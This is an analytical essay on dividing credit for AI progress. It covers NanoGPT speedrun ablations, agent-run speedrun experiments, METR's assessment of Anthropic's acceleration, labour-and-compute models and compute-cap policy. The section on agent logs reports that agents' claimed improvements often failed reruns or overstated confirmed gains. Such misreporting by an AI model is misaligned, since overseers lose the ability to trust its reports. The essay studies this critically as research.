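| One of the first 20 records was invented, against a third of later ones | No, this is a count |
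| Work moved from architecture towards optimisers and GPU code | No, as a description of what people worked on |
| Imported ideas contributed far more than invented ones | Yes, and also on where one idea ends and the next begins |
| Shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the speed-up | Yes |
| Records credited to agents would not have happened without them | The log can't show this in any order |

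Contributors' own estimates are not a reliable substitute for ablations. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a rough saving for each of 16 changes from 2025. The estimates add up to a plausible 28 seconds, compared with 32 in the log. But for five changes that each made up most or all of a record, the estimates total 8.5 seconds, compared with only 4.4 in the log. For example, the post's estimate for updating some of the weights only every other step is 4 seconds, but the whole record that introduced this change saved 1.7.

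### Muon and the model around it

The best test so far of the credit the log assigns to each change concerns Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun that developers of much larger models have since adopted. Record 3 introduced it and cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a gain of 1.26×. *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (Srivastava, 2025) reordered the speedrun's changes to measure Muon's gain on a modern model. A tuned model trained with Adam, the standard kind of optimiser, took 10 minutes 15 seconds, and one trained with Muon took 6 minutes 7 seconds, a gain of 1.68×.

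Much of the difference between 1.26× and 1.68× comes from how the records are grouped. Record 4 improved Muon, and record 6 spread Muon's calculations over the eight chips. Records 3, 4 and 6 together gained 1.63×. METR found only one invented idea in the first 20 records, Muon, so records 4 and 6 must count as imported or adapted. Moving them to Muon's class, with no new experiments, would raise the gain credited to invented ideas from 1.6× to about 2.1×.

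The 1.68× does not isolate the optimiser's effect either, because Srivastava's two models also differ in architecture. The Adam model uses *tying*, meaning the same weights read tokens in and predict them. The Muon model has a *soft-cap*, a limit on how extreme its raw output scores can get. Srivastava couldn't quickly remove these differences by tuning with the available compute, and presents them as an example of optimiser and architecture interacting.

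If that is right, a change such as record 8, which untied the weights and gained 1.11×, may be useful with Muon but not with Adam. Its credit in the log would depend on Muon having come first. I would not put much weight on this yet, since more tuning might have removed the difference. Settling it would require training models with each optimiser, with and without tying, and with and without the soft-cap.

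### Many small gains

The speedrun's gains are spread much more evenly than those in the historical study by Gundlach and colleagues, where two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. In the speedrun, the largest record accounts for 11%, and that record combined four changes. The five largest records account for 47%.

The contest's rules explain much of this contrast. Every entry trains a model of about the same size, so the contest can't measure how a change's value grows with scale. The first record already used a Transformer and the data never changes, so the contest also excludes gains from adopting the Transformer or improving the data. METR cites separate analyses by Gundlach and by Whitfill, which both put the growth in training efficiency since GPT-2 at 1.6 to 1.7× a year. Ho and colleagues' historical estimate is about 2.8×. The speedrun therefore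 supports the view that many small improvements add up at a fixed scale, but it can't test whether a few large ones dominate across scales.

There is some evidence that the combined gains carry over to larger models. In January 2025, Jordan scaled the code up to a model with 350 million parameters and trained it about 12 times as fast as that model's baseline, compared with a 15× speed-up on the small model at the time. Individual changes may not carry over. For example, Record 19 sped up the small model's output layer by using 8-bit numbers (FP8), but a later record for the larger model removed this change.

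### Logs made by agents

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code of one speedrun record and asked them to match the next, for 19 pairs of records. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. The agents used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date.

METR later started six newer models from record 78 and spent up to $10,000 on each run. It then reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The logs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed progress, but none of it appeared in the reruns. Claude Opus 4.8's listed changes add up to about 2%, while its confirmed gain was about 1.5%. For GPT-5.5, the listed changes add up to about 1.6% and the confirmed gain was 1%. Selection probably accounts for much of the gap. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected some of the confirmed gains as too closely fitted to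 the exact loss target.

METR discarded earlier runs that began from record 12 because the models seemed to remember later records. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". Ablating its final code could still have shown which changes helped, but not whether the agent had discovered them itself.

Prime Intellect has published much larger logs from another track of the contest, in which entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human entry. Prime Intellect also released the scripts, settings and agents' notes.

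An outsider can learn a good deal from these files about which parts of the final recipe matter. About 5% of the runs were leave-one-out tests. One especially thorough round of them, with some retuning, saved about 20 steps by removing harmful components, which is a third of Claude's lead over the human entry. Without those tests, a reader of the log would have credited changes that were making the result worse.

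The files don't show how to divide credit for the 60 steps between the agents and the people whose work they used. Both agents could read other entrants' public code, and later runs also started from each other's results. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times. One central component, Contra-Muon, came from a public entry that Claude found only because someone had restarted the agent. When Prime Intellect required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Separating these influences would require branch tests with and without access to new human entries.

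In August, Prime Intellect removed one of the influences by cutting off the agents' internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models. A claimed record had to pass a stricter test than the public contest's, with eight training runs on fixed seeds. The baseline needed 3,290 steps under this test instead of the official 3,250, so the agents' gains should be counted from 3,290. Claude Fable 5 reduced the count to 2,726 steps. However, no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the models may have learned many of the techniques they used from papers in their training data.

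The traces also contain direct evidence of interactions. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind an earlier record after a new mechanism made them useless. Once single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, which a strict keep-or-discard loop would have missed.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Two runs of the same model with the same harness typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with one harness and 2,974 with another. This 44-step difference is too small to credit to the harness. Fable 5's lead of 230 steps over Kimi K2.7 after 24 hours is much harder to explain by chance.

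### A test plan for five changes

The code of record 21 is a good starting point for ablations because it trains in about three minutes and contains all five changes in the table below. With each change in or out, there are 32 versions, few enough to test them all:

1. Try five learning rates for each version, with one run each and the training length adjusted so that the loss ends near 3.28. This takes 160 runs.
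2. Train each version four more times at its best learning rate with new seeds, twice slightly too briefly and twice slightly too long. Interpolate to find the time at which the loss would be exactly 3.28. This takes 128 runs.
3. Train the 350-million-parameter model eight times with the FP8 output layer and eight times without it, using the last record that included it. This takes 16 runs.

Prime Intellect's test implies that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If training 1% less raises the loss by about 0.002, the 128 runs would measure each change's average effect with a standard error of about 0.1% of training, and each two-way interaction with a standard error of about 0.2%. A pilot should check the 0.002 figure. All 304 runs would take about 33 hours, including compilation, and cost roughly $800 at the price Karpathy quotes.

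| Change | Credit in the log | Result that would change the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Muon instead of Adam (records 3, 4 and 6) | 1.63× | A gain well below 1.6× when both versions have the same architecture. The rest would belong to the architecture or to its interaction with Muon. |
| Untied weights (record 8) | 1.11× | A gain with Muon but none with Adam. Untying and Muon should then get joint credit. |
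| Soft-cap (records 9 and 18) | Part of 1.32×, then 1.05× | No gain with either optimiser. Record 9's credit would go to the changes made with it. |
| Attention window that widens during training (record 13) | 1.08× | A gain below 1.02×. Later changes would have made it largely redundant. |
| FP8 output layer (record 19) | Part of 1.08× | A gain on the small model but none on the larger one. The credit would apply only at small scale. |

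The Muon result matters most for METR's division because Muon accounts for about half of the gain now credited to invented ideas, measured on a log scale. The test also favors Muon, since contestants spent months tuning the rest of the code around it. If Muon's gain comes out above 1.63×, the overseer should tune the Adam versions further before giving Muon more credit.

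## Separating AI's contribution from compute and staff at a developer

Unlike the speedrun's records, which anyone can rerun, a frontier developer's year of research can't be rerun, and thousands of edits can't be removed one by one from its largest model. For a whole company, it is more practical to divide progress among the inputs to research: staff work, AI agents' work, and computing power.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

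METR tried to separate AI's contribution from that of compute and staff at Anthropic, in an assessment published in November 2026. It asked whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

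The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how one analyses the scores, and Bot Mutiny reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

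METR's conclusions rest on evidence of different kinds:

| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Data, but sensitive to the choice of models and method |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause this | Internal data, and METR is confident |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Judgment, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
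| Non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 | Judgment |
| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | Judgment, which METR calls substantially uncertain |

Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, so outsiders cannot check this attribution. The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace and losing AI would remove 80% of the extra 0.9, it would still move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

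*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. If METR is right about the 80%, most of AI's contribution so far must come from helping people work faster.

### Other causes of the faster trend

A trend can change for reasons that have nothing to do with coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's public index also started rising about twice as fast in 2024. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, arrived at that time, and agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's scores had no such break until late 2025, possibly because Anthropic adopted the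 same training method later.

This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because the industry's leading scores had already sped up once. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so its scores should show a second break if agents doubled Anthropic's pace, but not if reasoning training did. METR itself thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then.

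A larger model can also produce a jump that looks like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos, which is larger than the company's earlier Opus models, scored far above them in the spring of 2026. At the time, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's data are evidence against training compute as the cause of the longer trend, but a one-off jump could still explain part of it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and found that the line then had to be only about 1.6 times as steep as before. The graph has few points and wide error bars, so this shows only that the data are consistent with a smaller acceleration.

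Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a non-AI factor.

### A model of labour and compute

To divide the acceleration among inputs, one needs a rule for how they combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

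rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

A *Cobb–Douglas* production function can model the speed of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Labour is the combined work of people and AI. R&D compute is the computing power used to run experiments, as opposed to training compute, which goes into the finished model. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling R&D compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, and nobody has measured them at a frontier developer.

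Suppose that labour and R&D compute both quadruple. Progress then quadruples too, from 1 to 4 units a year. Labour's share of the three extra units depends on the order in which one counts the inputs:

| Order | Labour adds | Compute adds | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour first | 1.14 | 1.86 | 38% |
| Compute first | 2.13 | 0.87 | 71% |
| Average of both (Shapley) | 1.64 | 1.36 | 55% |

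About a third of the increase comes from the interaction between the inputs, and all of that third is credited to whichever input is counted last. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, and labour's share is 55% in either order.

If the company had twice as many researchers and AI made each of them twice as productive, labour would still quadruple, but AI's share on the logarithmic scale would be only 27.5%, with 27.5% for hiring and 45% for compute. That probably gives hiring too much credit, because in the formula, doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling everyone's speed. As Cotra observes, a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person.

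The formula describes a speed. Anthropic's staff and compute were already growing before 2025, and Cotra assumes that this growth only kept the pace steady, because each new discovery takes more work than the last. On that assumption, an input can explain an *acceleration* only if it started growing faster than before.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Steady growth, even this fast, would not explain a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. But the total includes training and serving customers, so spending on experiments could have sped up without a visible change in the total.

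### Credit for compute bought because of AI

Tadepalli accepts that training compute didn't cause the acceleration but argues that R&D compute caused much of it. When AI lets researchers write and launch experiments faster, they have more ideas waiting for chips, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company has a strong incentive to multiply its R&D compute by *K* too. If it does, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with 55% of the gain from AI and 45% from compute on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute, leaving 20% unexplained, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument.

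The argument is an inference about what Anthropic did, based on what it had reason to do. It includes some indirect evidence from METR's interviews, in which one researcher named ideas and compute as the remaining bottlenecks and others described trying many more experiments at once. But researchers could have run more experiments without getting more chips from the company, by making each experiment smaller or wasting less compute.

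The claim that AI's share is below 50% also depends on how easily Anthropic can add compute. Extra chips for research have to come from new purchases or from training and customers, and they probably become more expensive as the company takes more of them. Suppose the company adds R&D compute until the last chip costs as much as its results are worth. In that version of the model, AI's share changes as follows:

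| Rise in the cost of an extra chip each time R&D compute doubles | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 62% |
| 150% | 64% |

A cost increase of 15% per doubling is therefore enough to raise AI's share to half. A modest delay in obtaining compute is also enough, since AI's share would be 50% if Anthropic wanted four times as much R&D compute but had so far obtained only 2.8 times as much. Barlark reports that Tadepalli would be shocked by slow adjustment, because leading labs pay constant attention to how they allocate compute, but this attention doesn't make chips arrive sooner. Small changes in assumptions can therefore overturn the claim that AI's share is less than half. The broader claim that compute deserves a substantial share holds up well, provided that R&D compute did grow faster than before.

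AI's share also depends on the exponents. Companies that divide their budget efficiently spend on each input in proportion to its exponent. Barlark cites Epoch AI's estimates that developers spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which would put labour's exponent below 0.55 and reduce AI's share. But running the agents also takes chips, and counting those chips as labour rather than compute changes both the measured spending and AI's estimated share.

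AI's share of the increase in progress depends on which counterfactual is used. In the example where both inputs quadruple, suppose AI caused the entire increase in labour and the company bought the extra compute only because of AI. If AI disappeared and the compute stayed, progress would fall from 4 units to 1.87, so AI's share of the increase would be 71%. If AI had never existed, the company would not have bought the extra compute either, so AI's share would be 100%. The same difference arose earlier between removing a change from a finished system and rerunning the search without it.

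On Tadepalli's charitable reading, as Barlark reports it, METR may have credited AI with the results of the compute that AI attracted. In that case, the 80% and 44% figures can both be right. Including the attracted compute makes sense for measuring how much AI improvements sped up progress. Estimating the effect of a limit on R&D compute requires a different test, which keeps AI and removes the extra compute. In the example, this would reduce progress from 4 units to 2.14, a loss of 62% of the increase.

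### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold uplift as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee work four times as fast. The speed-up covers everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

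Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to the uplift that could have produced it:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
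3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra puts the required uplift at around 10, while stressing that it could be much higher or lower.

The figure of 2.5 to 3 depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If algorithms contributed a share *a* of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, they must now improve 1 + 1/*a* times as fast as before. A share between a half and two thirds gives Cotra's range. The historical estimate of 42% by Ho and colleagues would give 3.4, and a share close to 100% would give about 2.

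Whether the speed-up is squared affects the answer much more than the exact exponent does. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the required uplift is 3.5 to 7.4 instead of 4 to 9. If R&D compute rose in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli argues, the speed-up doesn't need to be squared and an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough at the start. The estimate of how much AI helps each researcher therefore depends on how credit for the compute is assigned.

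The effect of discoveries getting harder is the least certain. Suppose R&D compute normally triples each year, staff grows by half, and this growth was just enough to maintain the old pace. If AI alone has to sustain the faster pace for six months, the required uplift rises from between 4 and 9 to between about 8 and 40. Cotra's 10 is near the bottom of that range. Either the acceleration was more gradual, or discoveries get harder more slowly than this calculation assumes, or some of the extra speed came from elsewhere.

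Cotra finds it encouraging that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which matches the calculation. The match is only weak support, because people have been badly wrong about their own speed before and the calculation could easily have produced 4 or 30 under other reasonable assumptions.

### Direct estimates of labour uplift

In a July 2026 research note, Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

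The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time to other tasks, so eight times the code means that coding became about 23 times as fast per hour. The time saved gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have spent most of their time coding, so coding need only be about five times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91.

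The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines with access to AI, though with a wide margin of error. Dividing Anthropic's figure of eight by 1.8, and allowing for AI to help more with less important code, lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write code of little value because writing it has become easy or fun. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

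This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift a few months later. In Kwa's model, eight times the code would produce a tenfold uplift only if researchers also got 12.5 times as much done in everything else. Code output has probably grown since, and AI helps with more than code, but the gap is large.

Estimates of how much AI raises staff productivity vary widely. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. A person who finishes low-value tasks three times as fast has not tripled the value of their work, so studies that report only speed tend to overstate the benefit. Todd reports that Anthropic staff estimated that AI multiplied their productivity by 2 with Opus 4.6 and by 4 with Mythos, while Greenblatt estimated about 1.6. Multiplying staff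 productivity by 1.6 would raise the overall rate of AI progress by only about 20%.

| Estimate | Period | Uplift | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, reported by Todd | Spring 2026 | 1.6 | Judgment |
| METR's survey | March 2026 | 1.4–2 | Self-reported value of work |
| Anthropic staff, using Mythos | Spring 2026 | 4 | Self-reported productivity |
| Kwa | April–June 2026 | 2.5 | Code output and a model |
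| Cotra | October 2026 | about 10 | Worked back from the pace of progress |
| Anthropic staff, using internal models | Autumn 2026 | about 12 | Informal self-reports |

Models improved a great deal during 2026, so some of the increase from the top of the table to the bottom is probably real. But estimates for the same few months differ by a factor of more than two, and neither of the two highest figures is based on a direct measurement.

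Experiments avoid the problems of self-reports, but control groups have become hard to recruit. METR's first study found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI in early 2025, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried again with newer tools, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained probably benefited less from it, which would make the measured speed-up too low. Some also ran several agents at once, which made measurements of their hours on each task unreliable.

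METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that needed no group without AI. It randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a 1.8x speed-up.

This is better evidence than a survey because the models were assigned at random. However, it compares the newer model with the older one, not with working without AI. It also covers one task with a clear score, the kind at which agents do best. It counts only active human hours and leaves out the time an agent worked alone, so the calendar time saved may have been different.

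### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about what this use achieves. Its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes researchers who run several agents at once, contribute code faster and launch more experiments. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

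The best-known number from that report is that OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the figure counts how long agents run, in units of eight hours, so it does not mean that research is three times as fast. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much to the figure as one that spends the day finding a better algorithm.

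OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts its measures into three groups:

- **Inputs:** how much researchers use agents, how that compares with the cost of human labour, and how researchers spend their time.
- **Process:** measures of research activity and researchers' own views.
- **Outputs:** lines of code, experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

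Only the index measures how good the models are, so the other measures could all rise while progress stayed the same. The data on how researchers spend their time are still valuable, because Kwa's model uses them to determine whether coding has become a small part of the job or most of it.

Results also vary greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Such unevenness limits the total benefit. If agents did three quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would be at most four times as fast.

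Udinmwen also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. That is far more than most people earn in a day, so treating AI labour as free would badly distort any division between labour and compute.

OpenAI's figures mainly cover what goes into research and what researchers do, so the effect on progress remains unknown. For its assessment, METR measured progress first and then had to judge what caused it.

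### Data and experiments that would separate the inputs

Developers already hold some of the records that would narrow the disagreement:

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Monthly R&D compute, separate from training and serving customers | Whether experiments got more compute than the old trend |
| Compute that agents themselves used | How to divide chips between AI labour and experiments |
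| Monthly number of researchers | Whether hiring sped up |
| Hours spent on coding and on other work | How far faster coding raises total output |
| Compute plans written before each new model was available | How much compute the company added because of AI |
| Dates on which each team received each internal model | Whether faster progress followed access |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on AI's share of research and on the allocation of compute, and includes a first snapshot. To test Tadepalli's argument, outsiders would need a monthly breakdown going back to before October 2025. METR had planned a related check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment.

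Even complete records might not be enough to separate the effects of staff, AI use and R&D compute, because all three have grown together and one company can provide data from only a few models. Developers also choose how much compute to buy after seeing how productive their researchers are, the same selection problem that Whitfill found in historical estimates of algorithmic progress. Unplanned events may help, because a late delivery of chips changes compute without changing the AI, and an outage of an internal model changes AI use without changing compute.

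An experiment can vary the model and the compute independently. METR's pilot already assigns models at random, and a developer could assign compute quotas at random too. Combining an older or newer model with a small or large quota would give four groups. Suppose the newer model makes labour 1.8 times as productive and the large quota is twice the small one. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would be 1.38 times as fast with the newer model alone, 1.37 times with the larger quota alone, and 1.89 times with both. If compute is the bottleneck, the newer model will do little without the larger quota. The task would need to involve many experiments for the quota to matter.

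Such a test is feasible. If results vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, detecting a joint gain 22% larger than expected from the separate gains takes about 72 attempts in each of the four groups. At eight hours each, the 288 attempts would take about 2,300 hours, a little over one person's working year, plus the compute.

Short tasks can't show whether AI helps people choose better research directions over several months. To test this, a developer could give each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the rest. Teams share code and discoveries, so the teams without the model would benefit indirectly, and the measured difference would understate the model's effect. Withholding the model for a month would also slow some of the progress the developer expects from it, which gives the developer a reason to refuse.

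Random quotas would also not show how much compute the company buys because of AI, since the experimenters set the amount themselves. To find that out, the developer would have to record its R&D compute budget before staff get a new model, then each later increase and the reason for it.

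## How attribution changes forecasts and safety rules

People who agree on how fast AI has improved can still disagree about how fast it will improve next year, because some causes of past progress will grow and others will run out. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If AI's help with research caused most of the doubling, better models should raise the pace further, and Cotra warns that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If most of it came from one larger model or a new training method, the pace may fall back once that gain is used up. If it came from extra chips for experiments, the faster pace will last only while the supply of chips keeps growing fast enough.

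### When progress feeds on itself

A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether one would follow once AI can do all AI research. Better software would provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software again. But discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up.

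Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If the number of chips is fixed and AI researchers' output grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and 19% more if *r* is 0.8.

Eth and Davidson estimated the balance by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They found that software has probably improved faster, which puts *r* above 1. In that case, the first AI systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months.

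This estimate depends on attribution in two ways. First, researchers also got more chips for experiments every year, so some of the progress credited to their work may have come from the extra compute. Second, some algorithmic gains appeared only because training runs grew. Forethought's 2026 notes on scale-dependent changes use an early version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, in which algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. With training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, they would have become only 155 times as efficient, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven or eight.

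The table shows how these choices affect *r*. I assume the number of researchers grew by half each year and compute for experiments tripled. Where both inputs count, labour has Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and compute has 0.45.

| Cause of past software progress | *r* if efficiency doubled every 8 months | *r* if it doubled every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Researchers and experiments, which get cheaper as software improves | 1.4 | 0.9 |
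| Researchers and experiments, which stay equally expensive | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Progress would feed on itself in three of the six cases and fade in the other three, so attribution alone can reverse the forecast. These figures don't measure the true *r*, because the growth rates are round numbers and the doubling times leave out reinforcement learning.

Eth and Davidson expect something like the middle row. They accept that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments and that training each new generation could take months, but reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. Their argument works well for changes that an agent can test on a small model, but less well if the important changes help only large models, because small experiments would then miss them. Scale dependence therefore strengthens the sceptics'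 case in two ways. It means that past progress at fixed compute was slower, and it makes experiments harder to shrink.

Forethought points out that scale-dependent algorithmic gains could also make an intelligence explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithms useful, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at a much larger scale. An automated search that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOPs might find many improvements that give no benefit at 10²⁷. This possibility mostly widens the range of forecasts, because nobody can yet measure gains at those larger scales.

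### Whether a cap on compute would hold

The same attribution affects how long a limit on training compute would work. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. After five years, a model at the limit would be as capable as one that takes 243 times as much compute today, so the drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms. If the compute needed halves only every 13 months, the factor after five years would be about 25. The factor would be lower still without another change as large as the Transformer, which accounts for almost all of the 155×.

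If most gains are scale-dependent, a cap on compute also slows algorithmic progress, so there is less need to police research. But it becomes harder to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. Forethought cites a plan of this kind called AI 2040, under which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOPs by 2035. The difficulty is that scale-dependent changes get easier to notice as experiments grow. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so banning a few lines of research would probably not keep such an idea hidden for long.

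*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of a model's capability, which is a problem for caps on training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, since the claim covers only "most" models.

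Kaplan's figures are consistent with scale dependence. The 10²⁶ figure is an upper bound, so training compute may have grown a lot while staying below it, and researchers may have needed large experiments to find the better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limiting a developer's total research compute would therefore probably slow progress more than limiting the size of any single training run.

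### Anthropic's two-part threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

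- **Speed:** Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- **Cause:** it is "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to" automated research, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

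Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each triple in a year, which makes *effective compute* (the two multiplied together) grow ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

Anthropic's rule sets a low bar for attributing the company's acceleration to AI, because AI's share only has to be substantial. METR puts that share at about 80%, and Tadepalli's argument implies 44%. Either would plausibly count as substantial, so Anthropic can apply its rule without settling the dispute. The attribution would matter if AI's share were around 10 or 20%, or if Anthropic had to decide whether compute bought because of AI counts as compute or as automation, a question the policy leaves open.

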